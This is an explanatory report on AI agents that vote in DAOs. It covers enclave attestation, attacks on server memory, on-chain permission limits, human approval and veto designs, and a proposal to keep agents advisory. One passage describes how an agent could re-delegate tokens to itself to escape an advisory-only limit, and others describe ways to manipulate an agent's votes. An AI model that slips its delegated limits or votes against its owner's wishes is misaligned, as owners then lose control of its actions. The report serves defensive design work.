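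Suppose a DAO wants a Shade Agent to vote in a Governor on Ethereum. NEAR's *Agent Contract* describes the general procedure, which would work like this for a vote:

1. The owner deploys a contract on NEAR, approves the voting program's measurements and lists the machines that may run it. The owner also sets how long a registration lasts.
2. An operator starts the program in an enclave. The program creates a private key, which gives it a NEAR account of its own. It makes a new key every time it restarts.
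3. The program obtains an attestation that includes its account name and sends it to the contract's `register_agent` function.
4. The contract checks the attestation and stores the program's measurements, the machine's identifier and the expiry time.
5. The program reads a proposal, makes a choice and calls `request_signature` with the encoded vote.
6. The contract confirms that the registration is still valid and passes the request to the signing network.
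7. The network returns a signature, and the program sends the signed vote to Ethereum.

Including the account name in step 3 stops anyone from copying the attestation and registering a different account with it. The test in step 6 is

valid(a, t) = (mₐ ∈ Mₜ) and (pₐ ∈ Pₜ) and (t < tₐ + T)

Here mₐ stands for agent a's measurements, pₐ for its machine, tₐ for the time it registered and T for how long a registration lasts. Mₜ and Pₜ are the lists of approved measurements and machines at time t. If the owner removes a program's measurements from Mₜ, the program's next request fails.

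Developers can easily break this test. If a contract call fails, NEAR undoes all its changes, so deleting an expired agent and then raising an error would undo the deletion. The template instead deletes the agent and returns a second call, which fails in the next block. A developer who adds a voting function has to execute that second call, or the invalid agent's request will go through.

The program's own key only lets it call the NEAR contract. The Ethereum account with the voting power belongs to the contract, and the account's key exists only as shares. EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Report Lists 17 Eligible Signing Nodes in September* (2026) reports that the network has 17 operators and needs at least 11 of them to sign. A thief would therefore need 11 shares, but the agent could not vote if seven operators were offline or refused to cooperate. Changing the list of operators, the threshold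 or the software takes a vote of the existing operators.

The signing network protects the key but doesn't evaluate the vote, and it will sign at the request of a single valid worker (a running copy of the program). *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* sketches a stricter design where several machines run the agent and combine their key shares only after agreeing on an action, so one faulty machine couldn't cast a vote on its own. However, a language model may give different answers on different machines, so the operator would need a rule for disagreements.

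NEAR advises running several identical workers with different hosts, so that the agent keeps working if one fails. The contract must then accept only one choice per proposal. Otherwise, two workers could vote differently, and a Governor would count only the first vote to arrive.

### TEE_HEE's key and the seven-day limit

TEE_HEE, a bot built by members of Nous Research and the Flashbots project Teleport, kept its key inside the enclave, technically called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The bot had an X account and an Ethereum account, and its developers wanted to prove that no human was secretly operating either.

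The Ethereum account was simple to secure because the program created its private key in the enclave and never sent it out. The X account took more work. The developers gave the program the passwords for an email account and the X account, and it changed both passwords. It then removed linked phone numbers and apps, ended all sessions and produced an attestation containing the X account's name. Since the published code produced this attestation only after changing the passwords, it was evidence that the developers could no longer log in.

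The developers had not given up control of the X account permanently. Seven days after launch, the program printed the account's credentials in a log so that they could recover it. On the eighth day, the old attestation would still have passed every check, even though it no longer showed who controlled the account. Anyone relying on an attestation needs to read the code it identifies to see what that code does, both at launch and later.

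The two designs fail differently:

| Event | TEE_HEE's Ethereum account | A Shade Agent's Ethereum account |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fails for good | The key disappears, along with access to any money | Another machine running approved code registers and uses the same account |
| Developers change the code | The new program has a new key unless the old program passes on its own | The owner approves the new measurements and the account stays the same |
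| The person in charge turns hostile | They can switch the bot off but can't make it sign | They can approve a program that signs whatever they want |

Losing a key is less serious for a delegate than for a trader, because token holders can delegate to a new account. A hostile contract owner is a greater danger, because the owner can replace both the approved measurements and the contract's code. For this reason, NEAR's *Security Considerations* recommends a multisig as the owner. It also warns that anyone holding a leftover access key to the contract's account could withdraw the agent's funds.

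NEAR suggests that owners approve new code, wait perhaps a week and then remove the old code. The wait gives machine operators time to update, but it doesn't protect token holders, because the new program can register as soon as the owner approves it. A hostile owner could approve a program, have it vote on every open proposal and remove it the same day.

A compulsory delay before new code can register would help. Withdrawing a delegation doesn't affect proposals already open for voting, so the delay d has to satisfy

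d ≥ r + v

where r is the time token holders need to notice the change and withdraw, and v is the length of a vote. If ENS holders need two days and a vote lasts seven, the delay should be at least nine days. Removing dangerous code should need no delay.

In its original announcement, *Shade Agents*, NEAR suggested that a DAO could manage the approved code. If the agent votes in that same DAO, its votes could help pass a change to its own program. The contract can prevent this by refusing to sign votes on such proposals.

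### What an attestation leaves open

A program with bugs can still have a valid attestation, because the attestation only identifies the code that is running. If the ENS tutorial's agent ran unrepaired in an enclave, it would have a valid attestation and would still vote For whenever Claude put its answer in bold. In *Shade Agent Framework 2.0*, Hassall (February 2026) told users to upgrade because the previous version of the Shade framework had known critical vulnerabilities. NEAR stopped maintaining the new version 55 days later, and its security guidance says the framework never had a formal audit.

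Careless configuration can also make the measurements misleading. The application's measurement covers a file listing the software packages to load. If that file specifies the "latest" version of a package, two machines can load different code but report identical measurements. NEAR tells developers to identify each package by its hash instead.

An agent can receive false data even when its code is sound. It usually learns about a proposal from a blockchain node, and a dishonest node can supply the wrong text. In an example DAO built by NEAR, the agent returns a hash of the proposal with its decision, and the DAO's contract compares the hash with its own record. A match shows that the agent judged the real proposal. The contract can't check the forum debate this way because it has no record of the debate.

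The machine's host can also influence the agent's vote without reading or changing anything in the enclave. Shade's tools make an agent's logs public by default. If the agent logs its choice before voting, the host can stop it when the choice is unwelcome and restart it. With a model that chooses For in 30% of runs, a host who wants that vote has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting it within five runs. The agent should therefore keep its choice out of the logs until the contract has received it.

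None of these checks covers a model that runs elsewhere. TEE_HEE sent its questions to a model through OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledged that it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. The attestation covered the program that posted the answer but not the answer itself, so a dishonest service could have written the bot's posts. A Shade Agent that calls an outside model has the same weakness.

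### Putting the model in the enclave too

Operators can close this gap by running the model in attested hardware. *πCreds* (2026) describes this as practical now that enclave protection extends to the GPUs that run large models. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, so many language models run almost as fast as they would without it. With an open-weight model, the owner could approve a hash of the weights alongside the voting program, and anyone could check which model had judged a proposal. This takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof of inference, but checkers must trust the hardware.

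It also requires trust in the software that runs the model. In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, the NEAR ecosystem's AI company, through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (Park, 2026) reports that the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI said that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the secure hardware.

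The attacker also read the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents, but those agents ran on ordinary servers, in an older system outside the confidential environment. Of these two exposures, only that of the confidential requests is evidence about enclaves.

Someone who can run code inside an inference server may be able to change the model's answer from "Against" to "For", though Park doesn't report that the attacker changed any answers. An attestation made at startup would not reveal this change, because the server had loaded the approved software.

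### Three attacks on server memory

The NEAR AI attacker exploited a flaw in the software. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the enclave hardware itself. All three used an interposer, a device that fits between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted memory traffic and extracted the keys that sign attestations |
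| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Made several addresses point to the same place in memory and extracted secrets |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Recorded encrypted traffic, extracted attestation keys and forged an attestation |

Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the first two devices at $50 to $1,000, and CyberInsider reports that the TEE.fail team built theirs for less than $1,000. An attacker has to open the server to install the device, and TEE.fail also needs administrator rights. The server's owner has the necessary physical access and administrator rights, but a thief on the internet does not.

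All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the processor stores

c = E(K, a, m)

where m is the data, a is its address and K is a key that stays the same while the machine runs. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same c. An observer who learns what some encrypted values stand for can recognise them when they appear again, without ever finding K. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

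The forged attestation matters most for voting agents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team made an attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. A contract that checks attestations on a test blockchain also accepted it. The researchers could run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's checks, so running the model in attested hardware wouldn't have exposed them.

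Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their secure hardware protects against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. A software update can't change how the chip encrypts memory, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic.

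Flashbots, whose block-building system was among the targets, replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory and that operators of the real system have no physical access to its machines. This is a reasonable defence, but an attestation can't confirm it because, as Flashbots has also pointed out, the attestation looks the same whether the server is in a data centre or a garage.

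Later defences therefore try to establish where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that an enclave runs in a known data centre, while *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for the machine. Version 2.0 of the Shade framework added the list of approved machines. A stolen attestation key belongs to one machine, so the contract should reject attestations forged with it unless that machine is on the list.

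A long list weakens this protection because one compromised machine is enough to defeat it. Assuming each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 0.5% for five machines and 18% for 200. Shade's tools approve every machine in Phala's cloud by default, so an operator should shorten the list to the few machines the agent needs.

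Physical security can't be the only defence for enclave hardware, because some attacks use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted a root secret behind attestations from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. This attack doesn't apply directly to Shade, whose documented measurements are for Intel's TDX enclaves.

### What the attacker gains in each design

Anyone who reads TEE_HEE's Ethereum key from the machine's memory gains permanent control of the account, including its tokens and votes. Nous Research said its team could unplug the single machine that ran the bot. The enclave was meant to keep that team out, but their access to the machine may have made them the best placed to attack it.

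A Shade worker's memory doesn't contain the key to the Ethereum account. An attacker who steals the worker's own key, or registers with a forged attestation, can only ask the contract for signatures. How much this limits the attacker depends on the contract. The template's example function passes on whatever transaction a valid agent submits, so the attacker could request a transfer of everything in the account.

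NEAR strongly recommends adding restrictions to the contract to prevent this. For voting, the contract can accept only a proposal identifier and a choice, like the small program suggested for the ENS agent. A compromised worker could then misuse the votes but not the tokens.

The owner can also cut off a compromised worker by deleting its registration and removing its machine from the approved list. Both steps are needed because a deleted worker can register again with a valid attestation, and an attacker with the machine's attestation key can make as many attestations as they need. Removing the machine also cuts off any other workers on it.

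The signing network holds up better against a physical attack because opening one server gives the attacker only one of the 11 shares they need. But all 17 operators now keep their shares in Intel TDX enclaves, according to an October 2026 announcement cited by EconoTimes. The operators are therefore not fully independent, since a remotely exploitable flaw in TDX might expose many shares at once.

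### Buterin's personal voting models

Vitalik Buterin's February 2026 proposal would use enclaves for a different purpose, mainly to protect information about voters. Rodrigues (2026) reports that each DAO member would have a model, trained on their values, that would vote on thousands of routine decisions and refer only critical ones to that member. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, would reward good proposals and filter out spam.

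A model that votes on public proposals could run on the member's computer, but some decisions depend on information that a DAO can't publish, such as a job candidate's references. For these decisions, Buterin proposes enclaves or multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The member's model could run inside the protected environment, process the references and output only its vote. The references would stay hidden from the member, as would the model from the DAO, since it might contain years of private messages.

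Even a single vote can reveal private information. Suppose a member sets up a model to vote For only if the candidate's current salary is above $100,000. The vote then shows whether it is, and each additional model with a different threshold can halve the remaining range. Ten such votes would narrow a range of $1,024,000 to $1,000. Keeping individual ballots secret and publishing only the total makes this much harder.

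Secret ballots create a problem of their own, because the DAO still has to know that each voter is eligible. Buterin's answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a typical scheme, each member has a secret number s, and the DAO publishes a list L of the members' hashed secrets. To vote on proposal q, a member publishes a tag N and proves that they know an s for which

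H(s) ∈ L and N = H(s, q)

The first part shows that the voter is on the list without showing which entry is theirs. The second prevents double voting, because a second ballot from the same person would have the same tag. Token-weighted votes are harder to hide. If only one delegate has 150,000 votes, publishing that weight identifies the delegate, so the system has to hide the weight too.

Multi-party computation can then count the ballots. Suppose 1 means For and 0 means Against, and fewer than 101 people vote. A voter splits a 1 into 40, 75 and 88, whose sum, 203, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Each of three servers receives one of these numbers, adds it to the numbers from other voters and publishes its total. The sum of the three totals, divided by 101, leaves a remainder equal to the number of For votes. No server can work out an individual ballot unless all three cooperate.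 Each voter must also prove that their vote is 0 or 1, because otherwise one ballot could count as 50.

Running a whole language model this way is much slower because the servers must exchange data throughout a very large calculation. An enclave is more practical for the model, but attacks on its memory could then leak private conversations. An operator can respond to a stolen key by replacing it, but has no similar remedy for a leaked conversation.

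Rodrigues also lists preventing coercion and bribery as an aim. Secret ballots help because a buyer can't look up how someone voted. But a voter could still sell the secret number. They could also put it in an enclave running the buyer's program and prove that the program controls the vote, using the same technology that makes an honest agent verifiable. TEE_HEE's developers used attestation in much the same way to prove that they had given up an X account.

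### NEAR's AI delegates

House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders govern, planned to develop AI delegates in stages. When it announced a partnership with Stanford OpenLab, a university research lab, it said it was "actively developing verifiable AI delegates". Joint research would begin in January 2026 and lead to prototypes for the community to evaluate. The questions included whether an agent could vote without exposing private data and whether blockchain checks could keep it within set limits.

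House of Stake's published plan no longer mentions these delegates. Its priorities for April to December 2026 focus on economic policy and faster proposals.

House of Stake also paused its programme of endorsed human delegates. By 23 March, 425 addresses had locked NEAR tokens to gain voting power, but 139 had delegated it to another address, and 56 of those had chosen an endorsed delegate. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. This is a limited reason to doubt the demand for AI delegates, because the figures leave out everyone who never locked tokens, and personal voting models are mainly for people who don't take part.

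### Should people cast the vote themselves?

*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's diagnosis of low turnout and concentrated power but rejects his remedy. It argues that people should express their values directly, that cryptography should hide their votes from everyone else, and that AI should be limited to reading. Its proposed system, BeTrueCore, is still a theoretical design.

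Under BeTrueCore, each participant would make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours. Event Horizon attracted fewer than 20 voters per proposal when it let people direct 7 million votes by hand, which suggests that few DAO members would be likely to spend that much time. BeTrueCore also weights votes by the quality of a person's past "ethical judgments", which moves some control from the voter to whoever defines quality.

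The objection to inferred votes is stronger than the proposed alternative. A model trained on someone's past statements can miss a change of mind, and the person may never learn about the vote. Buterin's plan refers critical decisions to the person, but this safeguard depends on the model recognising them and fails when the model is confident but wrong. An attacker could exploit this by making a proposal to take treasury money look routine, as the Pepe Cash thief did, so the rules for when to consult the person have to come from outside the model.

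## Vote-only permissions and human approval outside the model

A smart account can enforce some of these outside rules. Its owner can give an agent permission only to vote from the account, and the blockchain will refuse any other request from the agent. HackQuest's *Regent* presents a hackathon prototype that works this way. The user signs a permission that lets an AI agent call `castVote` on one contract, a limited number of times, until a set date. The user can revoke the permission with a single transaction. Regent's live demo sets the limits at 10 votes and 30 days.

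The demo uses a voting board contract that Regent's developers deployed themselves, so it does not show that the prototype works in a real DAO. The same limits could apply to a Governor if the user named one as the target.

### From the user's signature to the contract's check

Regent relies on *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a common way for one account to act through another. The proposal calls this "delegation", but it differs from delegating votes. A voting delegate uses its own account to cast borrowed votes, whereas an agent using ERC-7710 makes the user's account cast the vote, so the Governor receives the vote from the user's address.

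MetaMask's *Delegation* lists the checks in the company's version, which Regent uses. A vote goes through these steps:

1. The user's account signs a permission that names an agent and lists its limits, called caveats. Each caveat contains the address of a small checking contract, called an enforcer, and the terms to apply.
2. The named agent, which Regent calls the orchestrator, signs a narrower permission for another agent, the analyst. This includes a hash of the user's permission, which links the two.
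3. Inside an enclave, a model assesses the proposal from four angles (budget, growth, security and access), and an arbiter chooses For, Against or Abstain.
4. The analyst sends both permissions and the encoded vote to a contract called the Delegation Manager.
5. The manager confirms that the analyst is the caller, that the signatures are valid, that the permissions link up and that nobody has disabled either of them.
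6. It calls the enforcer for every caveat in both permissions.
7. If they all accept, it makes the user's account call `castVote`. The enforcers can then run further checks on the result.

Regent's four limits amount to one test of a call c at time t:

allow(c, t) = (target(c) = G) and (function(c) = castVote) and (n < N) and (t < T)

Here G is the voting contract, n is the number of votes the agent has already cast, N is the maximum and T is the expiry time. According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, limits accumulate along the chain of delegations, so the orchestrator can't give the analyst more authority than it received. If any enforcer's check fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so a rejected vote doesn't count toward the limit of ten.

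This test doesn't depend on the model, so it is hard to bypass by persuasion. But it doesn't check that the vote matches the arbiter's choice, so a thief with the analyst's key could ignore the enclave and cast any vote within the limits.

### What the three standards supply

Rules like these need a smart account, and ERC-4337 gives such accounts a common way to receive requests. Under *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), the user sends a request called a UserOperation, and a service called a bundler packs several requests into one transaction. A shared contract, the EntryPoint, calls each account to validate its request and then carries it out.

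Under the ERC-4337 standard, someone else can pay the fee, so a voting agent doesn't need to hold money that a thief could take. Fee sponsorship is also the standard's main use in practice. Lee (2026), in *ERC-4337*, reports that sponsors paid for roughly 90–99% of monthly requests over the preceding year.

EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account point to contract code and gain similar abilities without changing its address. A delegate can therefore use it without asking hundreds of token holders to delegate again. Regent's developers used it for a vote on Base's main network.

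However, Safe, which makes multisig software, points out that the account's original private key still works. The limits apply only to the agent's key, so they achieve nothing if the operator leaves the owner's key on the agent's computer. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the chosen code has unrestricted access to the account.

| Standard | What it adds to a voting agent | Status |
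|---|---|---|
| ERC-7710 | A way to present and use a signed permission | Draft |
| ERC-4337 | An account with its own rules, whose fees others can pay | Final since mid-2026 |
| EIP-7702 | Contract code for an existing account | Final, and active on Ethereum since 7 May 2025 |

Alexandra (2026) reported ERC-4337's change to Final status on 10 June in *ERC-4337 reaches Final, Starknet private DeFi, Atomic cross-domain proofs, RLUSD goes multichain*. The date for EIP-7702 comes from Eco's *EIP-7702 explained*.

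ERC-7710 is the least settled of the three. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs*, an August 2026 forum post, found no discussion of it since April 2025. The post also points out that the standard specifies only one function, for using a permission. Caveats, chains of permissions and revocation are features of MetaMask's implementation, so a wallet could comply with ERC-7710 without offering any of them.

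### Three requests under the same permission

Suppose a delegate's account has 150,000 votes and also holds 500 ENS tokens. On 1 March, its owner signs a permission for an agent to vote in ENS's Governor up to 10 times before 31 March. The agent casts four votes in the first week, and then its key makes three more requests:

| Check | Send 500 ENS to a stranger, 12 March | Vote For a grant, 2 April | Vote For a disguised theft, 12 March |
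|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target the Governor? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the function `castVote`? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the agent cast fewer than 10 votes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it before 31 March? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The late vote fails even if it is a good one, while the harmful vote succeeds because it meets every condition the owner set.

According to Regent's demo, the AI "can never touch your funds". That may be true of the user's own tokens, but a vote can help empty the treasury that gives those tokens much of their value.

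The owner can narrow the permission further. `castVote` takes a proposal identifier and a choice, and MetaMask's *Caveats reference* describes an enforcer that requires particular bytes at a particular place in a call. If the owner uses it to fix the choice at 0, the agent can only vote Against. The agent then can't vote for a proposal that steals from the treasury or, under ENS's rule, help one reach the quorum. An attacker could still use the agent to block good proposals, but that would usually be easier to fix than a stolen treasury.

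### When the enforcing contracts go wrong

MetaMask's permissions are unlimited unless the user adds caveats. *MetaMask DeleGator* (Fisch and Roura, 2024), an audit of the contracts, identifies insufficient limits and wrongly chosen enforcers as one of the main security risks. Users think in terms such as "only let it vote", but the enforcers compare addresses, function codes and bytes.

The enforcer that could restrict an agent to voting Against works for `castVote` because both arguments have a fixed length and position. The Governor's `propose` function takes lists and text of variable length, which can sit elsewhere in the call, so the enforcer may inspect bytes that the Governor never uses. Fisch and Roura found that an attacker could completely bypass a simple check of this kind. An owner who wants an agent to submit only small grants therefore needs a different safeguard.

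Enforcers can also contain ordinary bugs. Yang and Legué (2024), in *Metamask Delegation Framework*, examined an enforcer that charges an agent for using a permission. They found two ways for an onlooker to use somebody else's payment for their own action, and MetaMask fixed both. Cantina's *Solana Foundation* describes a bug in a separate system, where a time limit didn't check the start date, so recurring transfers could begin too early. The developers fixed it, but the same bug in a voting permission would let an agent vote before its owner intended.

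Operators can test for such faults by trying to break each rule. Regent's app includes a button that sends a forbidden call and displays the refusal. A fuller test would also try a call to the wrong contract, an eleventh vote, a vote after expiry and a vote after revocation.

### Revocation that arrives too late

MetaMask's *Disable a delegation* explains that a permission can't be used once its owner has disabled it. In Regent, disabling the user's permission also stops every agent further down the delegation chain. But disabling a permission doesn't undo votes the agent has already cast, and a Governor doesn't let an account change its vote.

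A thief who obtained the analyst's key would probably use it at once. The number of harmful votes they could cast is at most

min(N − n, p)

where p is the number of open proposals on which the account hasn't voted. With six votes left and three open proposals, the thief could cast three votes within seconds. The owner might notice the first one and send a revocation, but a pending transaction is often visible, and the thief could pay a higher fee to get the other two votes in first. A small allowance that the owner renews often gives better protection than a large one that the owner expects to revoke in time.

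The timing of the permission check also matters, because the EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it carries out any of them. If a bundle contains a revocation followed by a vote, an account that checks the permission only during validation will accept the vote, even though the revocation takes effect first (see *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs*). MetaMask's design avoids this problem because the Delegation Manager checks for disabled permissions when it carries out the request.

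If the members of a committee's multisig sign a permission off the blockchain, the manager checks their signatures against the current membership each time the permission is used. If they record the permission on the blockchain instead, Fisch and Roura explain, it stays valid after those members leave, until the multisig explicitly disables it. A committee that removes a member should therefore also review the permissions it has recorded on the blockchain.

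### Votes that produce no contract call

These limits don't apply to an ordinary Snapshot vote, because the ballot is a signed message and there is no contract call for an enforcer to inspect. The agent also can't sign that message for the user's account, because the agent's key belongs to a different account.

Giving the agent one of the account's own keys would solve this but remove every limit, since the key could also sign transfers and new permissions.

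A contract account could instead accept the agent's signature for Snapshot ballots only. When a service asks such an account to confirm a signature, it normally supplies just the signature and the message's digest, which doesn't reveal whether the message is a ballot or a token approval. The account would also need to receive the message's fields, recompute the digest and check that the fields describe a permitted vote. Without custom code like this, the practical choices are the small filtering program suggested for the ENS tutorial's agent, or Snapshot X, where votes go through a contract.

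### PRECOP: approving a batch by its contents

A contract can't judge whether a permitted vote is wise, but it can require a person's approval. PRECOP, a design for Bitcoin wallets from April 2026, puts the approval between the model and the signer. *Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP* describes an agent that creates tokens in batches of up to 25 transactions:

1. The model reads the wallet's balance and current fees through a bridge, a program that connects it to an enclave.
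2. It proposes a batch. The bridge writes a file called a manifest, with eight fields that include the number of transactions, the total cost, the type of token and the destination.
3. A person reads the manifest and signs it with their own wallet.
4. The enclave checks this signature against the person's public key, which is part of its sealed policy.
5. The enclave builds the transactions from the manifest and signs them all.

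The signature works like the one proposed for Grok's wallet. It covers a hash of the whole manifest, and the model can't use the key that makes it. If the model changes the destination after the person has signed, the enclave refuses the batch. Even an extra line break would invalidate the signature, so the person signs a saved file rather than text copied from the screen.

The enclave builds the 25 transactions itself, taking the destination from the manifest and sending any change back to its own address. The person does not approve each transaction, which keeps the review manageable. However, the person has to trust the enclave to build what the manifest describes, and the enclave's hardware has the weaknesses discussed under Shade Agents.

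The approval also has gaps. The manifest has an identifier but no expiry date, and the design doesn't mention a record of used manifests. Without one, somebody could submit an approved manifest again with fresh funds. The enclave also signs single transactions within a spending allowance without a manifest, and it signs withdrawals from an older type of address without any authorization. A compromised bridge could send either kind of request, so human approval protects only the batches.

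A similar manifest could cover a week of ballots, but it would need to list the DAO, an expiry date, and the identifier and choice for each proposal. On Ethereum, an ERC-7710 permission can do the same for a single vote. The owner fixes both arguments of `castVote`, so the agent can cast only that vote.

### Bybit: approving one thing and signing another

Binding an approval to its contents doesn't help if the approver misunderstands what they are approving. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which kept it in a multisig that ran on Safe's software. They had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website that Bybit's staff used to approve transactions.

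The website displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction it sent for signing replaced the code that controlled the multisig. The signers approved it on separate hardware devices, which didn't show the change clearly. Once the new code was in place, the attackers could withdraw the money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

A safe approval needs two things to be true:

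what the person sees = what the person signs

what the person signs = what the system executes

Cryptography guarantees that the blockchain executes exactly what the signers signed. It did so at Bybit, where the signatures were genuine, but an altered website had shown the signers a different transaction from the one they were signing. Requiring several signers didn't help because they relied on the same website.

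PRECOP's manifest is easier to check because it is readable text, but its designers acknowledge that a compromised bridge could alter it before the person signs. A person who checks only the number of tokens could then approve a thief's address. To catch the change, they would need to compare the destination address with a copy from a source other than the bridge.

Votes are harder to check by eye. A Governor's proposal identifier can have 78 digits, so a screen can show the title of a harmless grant above the identifier of a proposal that steals funds, and few people would notice. The approval device should take the identifier from the message it is about to sign, look up that proposal through its own connection to the blockchain, and display the title, the choice and the decoded payload. The person should also receive an independent simulation of the payload through the same separate connection.

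### Approval, veto or advice

People can supervise a voting agent without approving every ballot. The agent could announce each vote and cast it after a delay unless somebody objects, as in Event Horizon's plan for a 22-hour veto. It could also have no voting power and only advise a person who votes.

| Design | Delay | Human effort | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each vote | Until the person signs | Reviewing every ballot | A harmful vote that the person misunderstood, or missed votes while they are away |
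| Waiting period with a veto | Fixed, perhaps one or two days | Watching every announcement and stopping the bad ones | Every harmful vote announced while nobody is watching |
| Advice without voting power | Until the person votes | Reading the advice and voting by hand | A harmful vote cast on bad advice, or missed votes while the person is away |

Approval and veto differ most when the person is absent. Without approval, the agent casts no vote. Without a veto, it goes ahead. Let a be the chance that a person who reviews a harmful vote lets it through, and u the chance that they don't review it in time. The chance that the harmful vote goes ahead is then

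with approval: (1 − u)a

with a veto: u + (1 − u)a

If a is 10% and u is 20%, these come to 8% and 28%. But the approval design also loses 20% of the good votes, or about 10 a year for a delegate who sees 50 proposals. Those missing votes could matter in a DAO that struggles to reach quorum.

The value of a won't stay fixed either. Fifty reviews of ten minutes each take a little over eight hours a year, which is reasonable for one DAO. A delegate active in 20 DAOs would need about 167 hours and would probably start approving ballots without reading them. A veto takes less work per ballot, but someone has to be available whenever an announcement appears, and an attacker could time an attack for a holiday.

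A waiting period also uses up voting time. If an ENS vote lasts seven days and the owner wants two days to object, the agent has to decide by the end of the fifth day and can't consider later arguments.

An owner could also give the agent standing permission to vote Against, but require a new permission, tied to one proposal, for each For vote. Since thieves need For votes, the owner would be reviewing the ballots that can do the most damage. The drawback is a bias towards rejection whenever the owner is busy, so this suits treasury payments better than urgent security fixes.

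### A design in which agents don't vote

A design paper by Research-Rachmaninov (2026) recommends that the AI agents of #B4mad "do NOT vote" in the group's DAO. #B4mad runs five agents, and its DAO is on a test network. The agents would hold tokens but delegate their votes to a human, goern, and could cast only advisory votes themselves. They could still draft and submit proposals. A 48-hour timelock would give people time to review decisions, and goern could cancel a proposal or freeze an agent's wallet.

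The paper recommends against letting agents vote, but it doesn't report a vote by the DAO to adopt this recommendation. The author's nickname, Romanov, is also the name of the group's research agent, so an AI agent may have written the recommendation.

The proposed contracts wouldn't fully ensure that the agents' votes stay advisory. An advisory vote would use the Governor's normal voting function and would have no effect only because the agent had delegated its votes to goern. But the agents' wallets could also call the token contract, where accounts choose their delegates. Unless the wallet restricted delegation, an agent could delegate its votes back to itself and cast binding votes on later proposals. Each agent would receive 1% of the tokens, so the five together could take back 5%. To prevent this, the wallet would need to permit delegation only to an approved human.

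The design also gives those votes to the person who would already receive 25% of the tokens as the founding team's share. That keeps a human in charge, but a DAO with more members could assign each agent's votes to a different person, or give the agents no tokens at all.
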